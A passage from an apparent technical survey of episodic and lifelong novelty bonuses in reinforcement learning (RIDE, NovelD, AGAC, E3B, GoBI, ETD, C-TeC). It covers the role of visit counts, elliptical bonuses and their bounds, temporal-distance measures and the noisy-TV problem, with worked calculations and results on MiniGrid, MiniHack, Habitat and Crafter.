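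NGU has also been used in neuroscience. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, trained a simulated fruit fly with 20 bonuses, one at a time and with no task reward, and compared the results with recordings from real flies. In the real flies, activity in one brain region predicted whether a turn 8 to 15 seconds later would be to the left or the right with 66.5% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for movement alone. Network activity in the fly trained with NGU predicted its turns with 65.4% accuracy, while most of the other bonuses gave near-chance accuracy or produced flies that never turned both ways. But the NGU fly's recent movements predicted its turns just as well, at 66.3%, so its network activity showed no sign of a plan beyond what its behaviour already showed. The closest overall match came from DIAYN, which rewards an agent for learning a set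 of distinguishable behaviours rather than for novelty.

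## A step counter that made every MiniHack screen new

Never Give Up compares embeddings because the images in Atari games seldom repeat exactly. In simpler environments they do repeat, so an algorithm can count how often the agent has seen the same observation in the current episode. RIDE, NovelD and AGAC, three bonuses that did well in small grid worlds, all include such a count. In MiniHack, every observation includes a step counter, which made each one new. The count therefore never rose above one, and NovelD failed on nearly every task.

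### Three bonuses with a count inside them

Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, reward the agent for changing what it observes. They train an embedding φ with the same two models as ICM, but their bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is the distance between the two embeddings, divided by the square root of a visit count:

b = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N(s′)

N(s′) is the number of times the agent has visited s′ during the episode, including the current visit. In a maze of seven rooms, a trained RIDE agent earned an average intrinsic reward of 0.049 for opening a door, 0.018 for a step forward and 0.007 for a turn. RND gave about 0.003 for each of these actions.

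The count discourages the agent from moving back and forth. Suppose two neighbouring states have embeddings one unit apart. Without the count, an agent that alternates between them for 200 steps earns a total bonus of 200. With the count, the bonus for each state shrinks as 1/√N and the total falls to about 37. An agent that takes 200 equally large steps through new states earns 200 either way.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *NovelD*, reward the agent for crossing from familiar to unfamiliar ground. If n(s) is RND's error on state s, the bonus is

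b = max(n(s′) − α·n(s), 0) if s′ is new in this episode, and 0 otherwise.

They found that α = 0.5 worked best. Suppose n is 0.2 in a corridor and 1 in the room at its end. Entering the room earns 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9, and leaving it earns 0, because the formula replaces negative results with 0. Without the first-visit condition, the agent could earn 0.9 for every round trip, or 0.5 per step for standing in the room, until RND's error there had shrunk. Setting α to 1 and keeping negative results would also prevent this, because the agent would lose on leaving the room what it had gained on entering, much as with a potential-based reward.

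AGAC (Adversarially Guided Actor-Critic) trains a second network to imitate the agent's policy, usually with a lower learning rate. Its bonus is the KL divergence between the two policies, which measures how much their action probabilities differ, plus β/√N. Here β is a weight and N, the number of visits to the current state, is the only part of the bonus that records where the agent has been.

### MiniGrid without the counts

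The papers that introduced these methods presented the counts as a minor part. In *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained the agents without the counts in MiniGrid, which the original papers had also used. All three methods failed to learn in the main comparison. On further MiniGrid tasks, they either failed or learned much more slowly.

The further tests of AGAC had only one run each, but another group found much the same. In *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022), AGAC without counts succeeded on only one task, whatever settings the researchers tried. That task was ObstructedMaze-2Dlh, in which the keys to locked doors are hidden in boxes. RIDE without its count also made slow progress there, so the two methods generally fail without counts, but not on every task.

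Raileanu and Rocktäschel had already tested a RIDE agent without the count. In a maze of 12 rooms, after training, it went back and forth between two states and saw at most 10 different states per episode. With the count, the agent saw about 100 and passed through each once on its way to the goal. The agent without the count still solved the easier tasks. Its training encouraged some randomness in its actions, which sometimes broke the cycle. If it then found the task reward, it could learn from that instead.

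A count was not enough by itself either, as agents that received only 1/√N solved none of the tasks in the same experiment. The formula for the bonus may matter. In their 2023 comparison of lifelong and episodic bonuses, Henaff and colleagues found that 1/√N did worse than a bonus of 1 for the first visit and 0 afterwards.

MiniGrid suits exact counting because little in it changes without a reason. Raileanu and Rocktäschel added a noisy television to it, a ball that took a random colour whenever the agent chose a particular action. ICM's results got worse and a count-based bonus needed more training, but RIDE still worked well. MiniGrid has only six colours, so the ball could turn one view into at most six, whereas a clock can keep producing new versions of the same view.

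### A clock in the observation

A MiniHack observation consists of a map made of symbols, a text message, and a list of statistics such as the agent's position, health and strength. NovelD stores whole observations in a table and treats two as the same only if they match exactly. One statistic, the number of turns since the game began, goes up at almost every step. NovelD therefore treats nearly every observation as new, even if the agent is stepping back and forth between two squares. Henaff and colleagues found that NovelD failed on 14 of their 16 MiniHack tasks.

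With the count stuck at 1, RIDE gives the full distance between embeddings at every step and NovelD's first-visit condition is always met, so both behave as if they had no count. AGAC adds the same β at every step, which rewards the agent for prolonging the episode. The step counter does stop at times, such as when the agent walks into a wall. Walking into the same wall twice may then produce two identical observations, so the count discourages little besides walking into walls.

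An obvious fix is to leave out the step counter and count something more useful. Henaff and colleagues tried this with NovelD on nine navigation tasks, where the agent must find its way through rooms or past lava, and seven skill tasks, where it must find and use an object.

| What NovelD counts | Navigation tasks | Skill tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The whole observation | Mostly fails | Mostly fails |
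| The agent's position | Solves most | Fails on all |
| The map of symbols | Solves some | Does poorly |
| The text message | Fails on most | Does very well |

In one skill task, the agent must walk to a wand, pick it up, and choose the zap command and a direction. Almost all of this happens on one square, so a bonus based on position counts doesn't encourage these actions. But each correct action produces a message the agent has not yet seen in the episode. In a maze with open doors, position counts are more useful than messages, because the agent can cross every room without seeing a new message unless it walks into a wall.

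Counting the map of symbols has a less obvious weakness. Opening a door changes one symbol on the map, so every square the agent has already crossed counts as new again. On a map of six rooms with lava walls, NovelD solved the task when the doors were open from the start and failed when they were closed. With five doors in a row, the agent could collect the bonus for the first room's squares six times, once before it opens any door and once after each. The doors work like a television with very few channels, but each change of channel gives the agent a reason to go back over old squares instead of moving on.

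To fix RIDE's count, Henaff and colleagues based it on positions or messages. They tried six bonus weights on a navigation task and a skill task, but RIDE never earned a positive reward on either.

The message count also has a flaw, which the table does not show. The skill tasks normally offer 78 actions, most of them useless for the task. Trying to pay when there is no shopkeeper prints a message about the missing shopkeeper, and fighting when nobody is there prints "You attack thin air." Neither action changes anything in the game. Agents rewarded for new messages learned to collect the bonus by running through many such actions.

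Henaff and colleagues therefore removed the actions that the tasks did not need, and all their results on skill tasks come from this restricted version. In DeepMind Lab, removing only the firing action had barely helped the ICM agents, which apparently found another distraction near the walls. Removing all the unneeded actions at once, as Henaff and colleagues did, requires knowledge of the task that a designer may not have.

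### From a count to an ellipse

Henaff and colleagues' E3B replaces exact counts with a measure that works on embeddings. The measure is easiest to derive by starting with a count.

Suppose an environment has d states, and the algorithm represents each by a list of d numbers with a 1 in that state's own place and 0 everywhere else. This is a one-hot vector. Multiplying such a vector φ by its own transpose gives a d × d matrix, φφᵀ, with a single 1 on the diagonal. Adding up these matrices over the episode gives a diagonal matrix of visit counts. The algorithm also adds a small constant λ to every diagonal entry, so that the matrix has an inverse even if the agent has not visited every state. The result is

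C = λI + the sum of φφᵀ over all earlier steps of the episode,

where I is the identity matrix. The bonus for the current state is

b = φᵀC⁻¹φ.

For one-hot vectors, each state's entry on the diagonal of C⁻¹ is 1/(N + λ), where N is now the number of earlier visits to that state. The bonus is the current state's entry. With λ = 0.1, the value used in MiniHack, the bonus is 10 on the first visit, 0.91 on the second and 0.48 on the third. After the first visit, it is close to 1/N.

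The formula works for any vectors, so E3B can use learned embeddings. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, λ is 1, and the agent has seen (1, 0) nine times. C then has 10 and 1 on its diagonal. Another (1, 0) gives a bonus of 0.1, a first (0, 1) gives 1, and a vector of length 1 halfway between them gives 0.55. The matrix describes an ellipse that is long in the directions where the agent has seen many embeddings and short where it has seen few. The further an embedding lies outside the ellipse, the larger the bonus.

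The measure only approximates a count of similar states. If the agent has seen (1, 0) and (0, 1) nine times each, the unit vector halfway between them earns only 0.1, even though the agent has never been there. Never Give Up would treat the same embedding as new because it is far from both stored points. E3B therefore depends on an embedding in which new places point in new directions, or at least lie farther along old ones.

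The bonus from a single noisy direction soon becomes small. Suppose the embedding kept the step counter as a separate coordinate proportional to the number of steps t. Its square is proportional to t², and the sum of its earlier squares to about t³/3, so the counter's bonus is roughly 3/t, or 0.01 per step after 300 steps. With exact observation counts, the same counter makes every observation new until the episode ends.

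The embedding comes from an inverse dynamics model, as in Never Give Up, so training does little to make it encode a step counter that advances after almost every action.

The algorithm updates C⁻¹ at each step by calculating u = C⁻¹φ and subtracting uuᵀ/(1 + b) from the old inverse, so it doesn't have to invert a matrix. In a timing test, calculating the bonus this way was about three times as fast as with full inversion. The matrix also stays the same size however long the episode is, whereas the memory used by Savinov and colleagues had to discard images once it held 200.

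### How much bonus an episode can hold

The elliptical formula limits the total bonus an agent can collect in an episode, whatever it does. The limit is a standard result known as the elliptical potential lemma. Suppose every embedding has length at most 1, λ is at least 1 and the episode lasts T steps. The argument then has three steps:

1. Adding φφᵀ to C multiplies the determinant of C by exactly 1 + b. The sum of ln(1 + b) over the episode is therefore the logarithm of the final determinant divided by the initial one.
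2. Every bonus is at most 1/λ, and so at most 1. For numbers between 0 and 1, b is never more than 2 ln(1 + b), so the total bonus is at most twice that logarithm.
3. The determinant is the product of the matrix's d eigenvalues. These add up to dλ at the start, and each step adds at most 1. For a given sum, the product is largest when all the eigenvalues are equal, so the logarithm is at most d ln(1 + T/(dλ)).

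The total bonus is therefore at most 2d ln(1 + T/(dλ)). The result of the first two steps appears in *Almost Optimal Batch-Regret Tradeoff for Batch Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021). *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) proves a version that allows larger bonuses but counts each as at most 1. The last step comes from *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited* (Carpentier, Vernade and Abbasi-Yadkori, 2020).

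The embeddings in E3B typically have between 256 and 1,024 dimensions. For d = 256 and λ = 1, the bound gives these totals:

| Steps in the episode | Most the agent can earn | Average per step |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 554 | No real limit |
| 1,000 | 814 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 1,890 | 0.19 |
| 100,000 | 3,057 | 0.03 |

No single step can earn more than 1, so an agent can never collect more than 1,000 in 1,000 steps, and a limit of 814 hardly restricts it further. The bound falls below the one-per-step maximum only when the episode is longer than about 2.5d steps, which is 640 steps for 256 dimensions and nearly 2,600 for 1,024. It seriously limits farming only when episodes are much longer than that. Joseph and colleagues trained their E3B agents on imagined sequences of about 15 steps, which were far too short for the bound to matter.

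The bound is also a worst case over all possible behaviour. An agent that stands still for 1,000 steps with an unchanging embedding of length 1 earns 7.5, and one that moves between two states with perpendicular embeddings earns 13.6. An agent that cycles evenly through 256 perpendicular embeddings earns about 527. How much bonus an agent can collect without travelling therefore depends on how many embedding directions it can reach from where it is. If the embeddings of television static spread over all 256 directions, watching it could be about as rewarding as exploring. In a very long episode, the average bonus from the static would still fall towards zero, which would not happen with Never Give Up's ten nearest neighbours. But the average bonus from real exploration would fall in the same way, because the bound applies to the total from all sources.

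E3B does not exactly meet the conditions of the bound, because it uses λ = 0.1 in MiniHack and nothing in its training keeps the length of embeddings to at most 1. If the lengths did stay within 1, a single step could earn up to 10, and the same argument with a larger constant (10/ln 11 in place of 2) would limit the total bonus over 1,000 steps to about 3,940. That is again a large share of the 10,000 the agent could earn if every step were entirely new.

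### Sixteen tasks and a thousand buildings

Henaff and colleagues trained E3B on 16 MiniHack tasks using the complete observation, including the step counter. They trained each agent for 50 million steps and ran each method five times per task. E3B clearly beat ICM, RND, RIDE and every version of NovelD on the mean, the median and the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the runs). NovelD could match E3B on one type of task when it used the right count for that type, but E3B did well on both types without anyone having to specify what to count.

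Three further experiments changed one part of E3B at a time, and all three versions did significantly worse:

- The embedding network kept its random initial weights.
- The embedding came from the policy network instead of an inverse dynamics model.
- The matrix C covered all of training instead of the current episode.

The result for random weights suggests that the ellipse cannot handle irrelevant detail on its own. A random network mixes the clock with the map, the messages and the other statistics instead of giving it a separate coordinate. This can spread the clock's effect over many directions, and the bonus has to shrink along each one separately. Nobody measured how much of the failure was due to the clock. The choice of λ mattered much less, with no significant difference between values from 0.01 to 1.

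E3B did not solve the problem of useless messages. With all 78 actions available, its agents farmed messages much as NovelD's did. Henaff and colleagues suggest that the inverse dynamics model causes this. If the game prints a different message for each useless action, the message identifies the action, so training favours an embedding that keeps it. The embedding can drop the clock, which doesn't depend on what the agent does, but not the messages, even though both are irrelevant to the task.

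The last test used Habitat, a simulator of real indoor spaces, with 1,000 scanned buildings. The agents received camera images, depth, position and compass heading, but no task reward. Henaff and colleagues measured how much of the floor plan the agents saw in buildings they had not encountered in training. Over three runs per method, agents trained with E3B saw significantly more than those trained with ICM, RND or NovelD, or those acting at random.

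The comparison put NovelD at a disadvantage. Storing full images would have been too slow, so its count used a thinned-out image together with the agent's position and heading. Each new heading at a spot counted as a first visit. Because the agent turns 10 degrees at a time, it could collect 36 first visits at every stop without seeing much more of the building.

### When to bring in a lifelong bonus

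E3B has no lifelong part, so it shares the weakness of every purely episodic bonus. In the fixed maze described earlier, where the agent has time to explore only one of M corridors per episode, it has a 1/M chance of settling on the right one.

In the 2023 study, Henaff and colleagues explain this with a function that assigns a value to each position or message the algorithm counts. On a given map, that value is the lowest expected task reward among the states where the position or message occurs, assuming the agent acts as well as possible from there on. A lifelong bonus works if this function is nearly the same on every map, because it leads the agent through one part of the space of positions or messages after another, and a part that turns out to be valuable on one map is valuable on all of them. If the function changes from map to map, the agent may use up the bonus for a position long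 before it gets a map where that position holds the goal. An episodic bonus avoids this, but the agent must then cover the whole space in every episode, which is impossible if episodes are too short.

To test the explanation, they measured how similar the function was on randomly chosen pairs of maps, where 1 means identical. In the maze of lava-walled rooms, the similarity was 0.20 for positions and 0.95 for messages. The lifelong bonus had failed with positions on endlessly new maps but succeeded with messages. In a task about finding a key, the similarity for messages was 0.99, and the lifelong bonus scored 0.97 compared with 0.89 for the episodic one.

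A second comparison adds nothing to the finding that the lifelong bonus does worse with more maps. As the number of maps in training rises from 1 to 3, 5 and 10, the similarity for positions falls from 1 to 0.47, 0.36 and 0.28, and the lifelong bonus's score falls with it. But these similarities follow from the number of maps alone. Two random draws from three maps give the same map a third of the time, and 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.198 = 0.465, exactly the published value before rounding. The same calculation gives the other two values. The contrast between positions and messages is therefore the better evidence.

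A designer often can't tell in advance how much different maps have in common. Henaff and colleagues therefore multiplied the two bonuses. The first visit in an episode earns 1/√N, where N is the count over all of training, and later visits in that episode earn 0. Suppose each corridor has 100 squares. After 400 trips down the same corridor, another trip earns 100 × 0.05 = 5, while a corridor the agent has never entered earns 100. The episodic bonus still stops the agent from earning anything by going back and forth within an episode.

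The product of the two bonuses scored 0.91 in the fixed maze of corridors, where the episodic bonus alone had scored 0.10. On endlessly new lava maps, it scored 0.83 when counting positions, compared with zero for the lifelong bonus alone, and 0.97 when counting messages. It scored 0.99 in the key task. In each case, it came close to or beat the better of the two separate bonuses.

Count-based bonuses again require someone to choose what to count, so the study also combined E3B with lifelong bonuses based on neural networks. On 16 MiniHack tasks, multiplying E3B by RND or by NovelD's novelty difference greatly improved the median and interquartile mean, while adding the lifelong bonus to E3B gave no notable improvement. Henaff and colleagues point out that the episodic part soon dominates a sum, because only the lifelong part shrinks during training. In a product, however small the lifelong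 part becomes, it still determines which of two places with equal episodic novelty gets the larger bonus.

The product does not necessarily fade, though, because the algorithm divides the bonus by a running estimate of its standard deviation. When all bonuses shrink together, this division restores much of their size. An agent trained this way can still face the conflict between bonus and task that hurt Never Give Up in *Pong*.

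In this setting, Never Give Up's episodic bonus combined with NovelD's lifelong part did better than no bonus but much worse than the versions with E3B. This may be because the episodic bonus uses plain Euclidean distance, so one coordinate with a large range can outweigh the others. E3B prevents this by dividing by the spread in each direction.

With image observations, neither kind of bonus was best everywhere. E3B did well in Habitat, where every episode has a different building, and ICM and RND did poorly. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, which is the same in every episode, RND did well and E3B did poorly, even with a random embedding, the one that worked best for it there. The product of the E3B and RND bonuses nearly matched RND in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In Habitat it did better than RND alone but worse than E3B alone, so adding the lifelong bonus to E3B still hurt when every episode had a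 new building.

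## Better measures of how far apart two states are

The reachability network of Savinov and colleagues only predicts whether two states are within k steps of each other. Two later methods, GoBI and ETD, also judge novelty by the number of steps between states. GoBI fills the episodic memory with states the agent could reach as well as states it has visited, and ETD estimates a graded distance.

### The empty dead end

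Fu, Peng and Lee (2023), in *Go Beyond Imagination*, argue that a reachability bonus rewards pointless walks. Suppose an agent stands at the entrance to a dead end and can see that it is empty. The far end is more than k steps from everything in memory, so the agent earns a bonus for walking there, even though it learns nothing on the way and loses time it could have spent elsewhere.

Their method, GoBI, is meant to make such places old before the agent enters them. At every step, the algorithm does the following:

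1. It feeds the current observation and each possible action into a world model, a network that predicts the next observation.
2. It adds the current observation and all the predictions to the episodic memory, leaving out any that are already there.
3. It counts the new entries. This number is the episodic bonus.
4. It multiplies the episodic bonus by a lifelong bonus, 1/√N in the MiniGrid tests.

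The remedy is more limited than the example suggests, because the world model in the main MiniGrid experiments predicted only one step ahead. If every square of the alley looks different, each step forward still adds something to the memory, and the agent keeps earning a bonus nearly to the end. To remove the bonus for entering the alley, the model would have to predict as many steps ahead as the alley is long.

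In a MiniGrid task with a corridor and side rooms, GoBI agents had stopped entering empty rooms after 3.5 million steps, while a NovelD agent was still walking into one after 11 million. Prediction may not explain all of this difference. GoBI stored the agent's views without its position, so a second empty room of the same size produces views already in memory. NovelD counted full grid states, which differ for every square the agent occupies. Fu and colleagues did not test a version of GoBI that stored only the views the agent had actually seen. But when they replaced the learned world model with the environment's true rules, looking further ahead generally sped up exploration, so prediction does seem to contribute.

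GoBI needed fewer steps than NovelD, RIDE, RND and episodic curiosity on all 12 MiniGrid tasks in the comparison. On one task, with locked doors, hidden keys and a ball in the way, it needed about a third as many steps as NovelD. But it took about twice as much computing time per step.

In one ablation, Fu and colleagues rewarded the agents whenever their memory grew, regardless of how much it grew. The agents exploited this by preferring actions that added only a little at a time, which let them collect the bonus more often, and they performed far worse.

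Fu and colleagues also saw farming in reachability agents. In their own version of episodic curiosity for MiniGrid, agents headed for the corners of rooms, which look less like the stored views than the middle does. If a corner was unfamiliar enough to earn a bonus but not unfamiliar enough to enter the memory, the agent stayed there and kept collecting the bonus. This can happen only when the threshold for storing an observation is higher than the point where the bonus turns positive. In Savinov and colleagues' mazes the two were the same. Fu and colleagues searched for a better threshold but found none, because the scores varied from corner to corner. Their version never learned the tasks well, but *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* reports fairly good MiniGrid results for another version, so the failure may be due more to the settings than to the method.

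### A spiral maze

In a spiral corridor, squares on either side of a wall are neighbours on the map but may be dozens of steps apart. *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, which introduced ETD, uses a 17 by 17 spiral to compare three measures of distance. Each network trained on 100 recordings of 50 steps and then estimated the distance from every square to one marked square.

The Euclidean distance between inverse-dynamics embeddings, which Never Give Up uses, did not rise smoothly along the corridor. The reachability classifier identified the squares close to the marked one but gave most of the others about the same score. ETD's distance closely followed the true path length.

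The classifier's training target is the same for a gap of 30 steps as for a gap of 300, so training doesn't teach it to rank distant squares by how far away they are.

### From travel times to a bonus

ETD uses the successor distance, which Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, developed for agents that have to reach given goals. Imagine stopping an agent after a random number of steps, where a delay of k steps has probability (1 − γ)γᵏ. Let p(y | x) be the probability that an agent starting in state x is in state y at that moment. The successor distance from x to y is

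d(x, y) = log [ p(y | y) / p(y | x) ].

The distance from a state to itself is zero, and the less often the agent gets from x to y within a reasonable time, the larger d(x, y) becomes. The same quantity can be written as

d(x, y) = −log E[γᴴ],

where H is the number of steps the agent takes to reach y for the first time and E is the average over all the ways the journey can go. If it always takes exactly H steps, the distance is H·log(1/γ). With γ = 0.99, as in ETD, each such step adds about 0.01.

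Myers and colleagues wanted a measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from x to z is never more than the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z. They proved that the successor distance satisfies it even if the environment is random.

ETD learns the distance by contrastive training on batches of 512 pairs, each consisting of a state x and a later state y from the same episode. The network learns to match each x to its true partner among all the later states in the batch, and each y to its true partner among all the first states. It gives every possible pair the score c(y) − d(x, y). The term c(y) accounts for some states being common everywhere, and ETD discards it after training. The architecture of the part that computes d keeps the distance from a state to itself at zero. With enough data and a large enough batch, d is the successor distance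 under the agent's current policy.

The bonus for a new state is its smallest distance from any earlier state in the episode:

b(s) = the minimum of d(m, s) over all states m in memory.

ETD stores every state, with no novelty threshold, so an agent earns nothing by standing still. This removes the incentive that kept earlier agents in the corners of rooms.

Storing every state also limits the size of the bonus, which the paper doesn't discuss. The memory always contains the agent's previous state, so the bonus can never exceed the distance of the last step. If d measured the fewest possible steps, every new state would earn the same 0.01, and ETD would amount to a first-visit bonus. Savinov and colleagues had left familiar images out of their memory to avoid a similar problem.

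ETD's bonus varies because d depends on the policy. A state that the agent usually needs many attempts to reach counts as far away, even if the agent reached it in one step this time. Picking up a key or opening a door may therefore earn a larger bonus than taking another step across a room. On this reading, the ranking of distant squares in the spiral maze shows that the network learned good distances, but the bonus makes little direct use of that ranking.

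### Grid worlds, a survival game and 3D mazes

*Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* compares ETD with seven other methods on eight MiniGrid tasks, with five runs each. The hardest task, ObstructedMaze-Full, has nine rooms, and the agent has to find keys hidden in boxes and move balls that block the locked doors. ETD nearly reached the best possible score there within 20 million steps, half as many as NovelD, the strongest of the other methods, needed. GoBI had needed up to 70 million steps, but with a different learning algorithm. Nobody ran ETD and GoBI side by side because GoBI's predictions took too much computation.

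In a second comparison, the researchers added Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.1 to every observation, so no observation occurred twice. NovelD failed completely, for the same reason as with MiniHack's step counter. E3B still worked reasonably well, as did DEIR, an episodic bonus whose network learns to tell real transitions from false ones. ETD did better than both.

The other main tests used images. Crafter is a survival game with 22 achievements, such as finding water or making tools, and the MiniWorld task is a first-person maze with a new layout in every episode. ETD matched or beat DEIR, NovelD and plain PPO in both.

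Several ablations show which parts of the method matter:

- **The minimum.** ETD explored less efficiently when its bonus was the 10% quantile of the distances, the distance to the tenth-nearest state, or the average over the ten nearest.
- **The distance.** With the same minimum formula, inverse-dynamics and DEIR-style embeddings did about as well as ETD on a task with one key and one door, but worse on a smaller ObstructedMaze.
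- **Asymmetry.** A journey can be harder in one direction than in the other, and the successor distance allows for this. A symmetric version performed almost identically.

The minimum worked best here, although Savinov and colleagues had found the single closest memory too sensitive to errors. ETD's network apparently mistakes distant states for nearby ones less often. With the minimum, a single stored match also reduces the bonus to zero, so the agent cannot keep earning it by cycling through the same places, as it could in principle with the 90th percentile.

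The result for asymmetry probably reflects the tasks. An agent in a MiniGrid maze can usually walk back the way it came, so there is little asymmetry to learn. The result might differ in a world with ledges that the agent can jump off but not climb back up.

### How far away is the next channel?

*Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* states that temporal distance does not depend on how states are represented, and that this mitigates the noisy TV problem. The first claim is true, since replacing every picture in a maze with a different one would not change the travel times. But this may not help with a noisy TV, because a television adds new states to the environment, and those states have their own travel times.

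The definition allows an exact calculation, which the paper does not make. Suppose an agent watches a screen that shows one of m equally likely pictures and draws again at every step. Nothing else changes. The chance of reaching a particular other picture is 1/m at each step, so

E[γᴴ] = (γ/m) / (1 − γ + γ/m),

and the distance is

d = log(1 + m(1 − γ)/γ).

With γ = 0.99, this gives the following values. The third column converts the distance into steps along a corridor where the agent never turns back and each step adds 0.01.

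| Pictures | Distance to a picture not yet seen | Equivalent steps in a corridor | Fewest possible steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 | 3 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.26 | 26 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 240 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.2 | 917 | 1 |

An exact version of ETD would therefore give the same reward for one new picture out of 30 as for 26 new squares of corridor. The memory limits the total, because a picture the agent has already seen in the episode is at distance zero. Seeing all 30 pictures takes about 120 steps and earns a total reward of 7.7, the same as a corridor of about 760 squares. With static, there is always a new picture, and each one is extremely far from the states in memory.

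The corridor is a low standard of comparison because an agent that walks straight earns little bonus for each square. If the agent wanders back and forth at random in a long corridor, the distance to the next square is 0.14 instead of 0.01, so a new picture is worth only about two squares. As the agent learns to walk straight, the bonus for each square falls while the bonus for a new picture stays the same.

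The problem is worse when the picture changes only if the agent presses a button. If the policy presses on a fraction q of its steps, m in the formula becomes m/q. For 30 pictures and a policy that presses on one step in ten, the distance is 1.4, or about 139 corridor steps. At one press in a hundred, it is 3.4, or 343 steps. The reward for the next press therefore grows as the policy presses less often. The online version of episodic curiosity may have had a similar problem in DMLab.

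The original definition by Myers and colleagues avoids the effect of q because it uses whichever policy makes the distance smallest. The effect of m remains because no policy can choose the picture, so thirty pictures are still 26 steps apart.

"Steps to reach" can mean the fewest possible steps or the expected number. Myers and colleagues point out that the common definitions of distance agree only if the environment is deterministic. Savinov and colleagues' argument about distance requires the fewest possible steps, while ETD uses an average over trajectories.

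Measuring distance by the fewest possible steps treats every outcome that could follow an action as equally near, however unlikely. If a door opens on one attempt in a thousand, the room behind it is as close as the next square of floor, and a bonus based on that distance would give the agent no special reason to keep trying. A bonus based on the expected number of steps would reward the agent for getting through the door, but it would also reward the agent for seeing a rare picture on a television, because both take many steps on average to reach.

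### What the network leaves out

The calculation gives the exact distance between observations, but ETD's results with Gaussian noise show that its network does not learn that distance. With continuous noise, the chance that a particular observation recurs is zero, so every observation is infinitely far from every other. An exact ETD bonus would be the same everywhere and as useless as NovelD's. Since ETD explored well, its network must have been insensitive to most of the noise.

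*Temporal Representations for Exploration* gives a reason why contrastive training ignores noise. If the noise comes from the same distribution at every step, it does not help the network match later states to earlier ones, so representing it does not reduce the training loss.

When a screen changes at every step, a picture doesn't help predict what the screen will show one step or a hundred steps later, but it does match itself at a delay of zero. At γ = 0.99, the definition gives a delay of zero a probability of 1%, which accounts for the entire distance of 0.26 between pictures. If the algorithm draws only delays of one step or more, the best possible network gives all the pictures the same score and puts them at distance zero. *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* describes the training delays as geometrically distributed, but a geometric distribution can start from either 0 or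 1. Whether new pictures produce a novelty reward with a perfectly trained network could therefore depend on where the sampling starts.

Noise that the agent controls is different, because a picture that stays until the next press carries information about elapsed time, as in the DMLab tests. ETD's noise tests do not cover this case. They used Gaussian noise and a spiral maze with randomly coloured walls, and the agent could not influence the noise in either.

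Hou and colleagues did test this case with random photographs, which reduced ETD's coverage. A network could treat all photographs as one kind of state, so that only the first would earn a reward, but it would have to learn what photographs have in common.

Their test with handwritten digits is weaker evidence against ETD than it seems. Only the random transition changed the image, and ETD's distance from an image to itself is zero by design. ETD should favour that transition for this reason alone, even if a 1 were always followed by the same 2, so the test cannot show whether ETD favours randomness or just change.

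### Temporal distance in newer methods

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compares an agent using RND with one using SGCRL, a contrastive method that trains an agent to reach a goal. Both were tested in a four-room maze, where one room added a coordinate to the agent's state that changed at random at every step. The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the noisy room as the SGCRL agent. The noise reduced the success rates of both, by about 11% for RND and 8% for SGCRL. These results fit the idea that contrastive training ignores noise redrawn at every step. But the SGCRL agent was also heading for a goal, which gave it less reason to linger anywhere.

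*Temporal Representations for Exploration* also derives its bonus, C-TeC, from contrastive training, but without an episodic memory. C-TeC rewards the agent for actions whose later consequences are hard to tell apart from those of other actions. Unlike ETD's bonus, which depends on how far the agent has come, C-TeC depends on where the agent might end up.

In a comparison without task rewards, C-TeC and ETD did about equally well with a four-legged robot in a maze. C-TeC covered more ground with a humanoid robot, though its results varied more, and it did much better in Crafter. ETD did better when a robot arm had to move a cube between bins. The researchers tried several settings for C-TeC, their own method, and kept the best, but used ETD's published settings, so the comparison may favour C-TeC.

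They also built two small environments to show the difference. In one, the agent chooses between two branches with the same layout. It moves down one level per step in the left branch, but in the right branch it has a 90% chance of staying where it is at each step. ETD chose the slower branch and C-TeC chose the faster one.

The television formula explains why an ETD agent prefers the sticky branch. A one-in-ten chance of advancing at each step is equivalent to waiting for one particular picture out of ten, so each level of the sticky branch is 0.096 from the previous one, compared with 0.01 on the fast branch. The agent earns nearly ten times as much reward per level on the sticky branch, although there is no more to discover. In a real task, an agent could similarly learn to prefer slow terrain such as mud to a paved road.

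The other environment is a tree in which moving down from the first level usually fails. ETD's agent kept trying until it reached the deepest node, then stayed there. It earned no bonus for staying, because that state was already in memory. C-TeC's agent waited at the first level, where it collected a bonus for being able to reach several different places, though it did not go to them.

The most recent method, from *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026), applies ETD's bonus to teams. It gives each agent its own memory and successor-distance network. Each network receives only its own agent's state, which keeps the problem small and prevents teammates' unpredictable movements from making a place the agent has already visited look new.

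An agent's exploration can still disrupt its team's work, so Son and colleagues limit when the bonus is used in training. Each agent has an exploration budget, a target for the bonus it should collect in an episode. For each action, the algorithm compares how much better than usual the action was for the task with how far the agent's expected bonus exceeds its remaining budget. If the first number is smaller, the algorithm trains the agent on the task reward. Otherwise, it trains the agent on the bonus. Among episodes that beat a running standard for the task, the algorithm picks the most exploratory and moves the budgets towards the ones used in it. The method outperformed strong baselines on three sets of cooperative tasks.

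This arrangement limits the damage a distracting bonus can do once the agents are earning rewards. It helps less at the beginning of a task with sparse rewards. If no episode has earned any reward, none can beat the standard, and the budgets keep their initial values.

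## What happens when the novelty memory fills up, is wiped or is hidden from the policy

Once the algorithm has deleted every record of a place from memory, it treats that place as new, even if its measure of distance is perfect. The algorithm usually uses the memory only to calculate the bonus, so the policy often has to look for new places without a record of which ones the agent has already visited.

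### Laps longer than the memory

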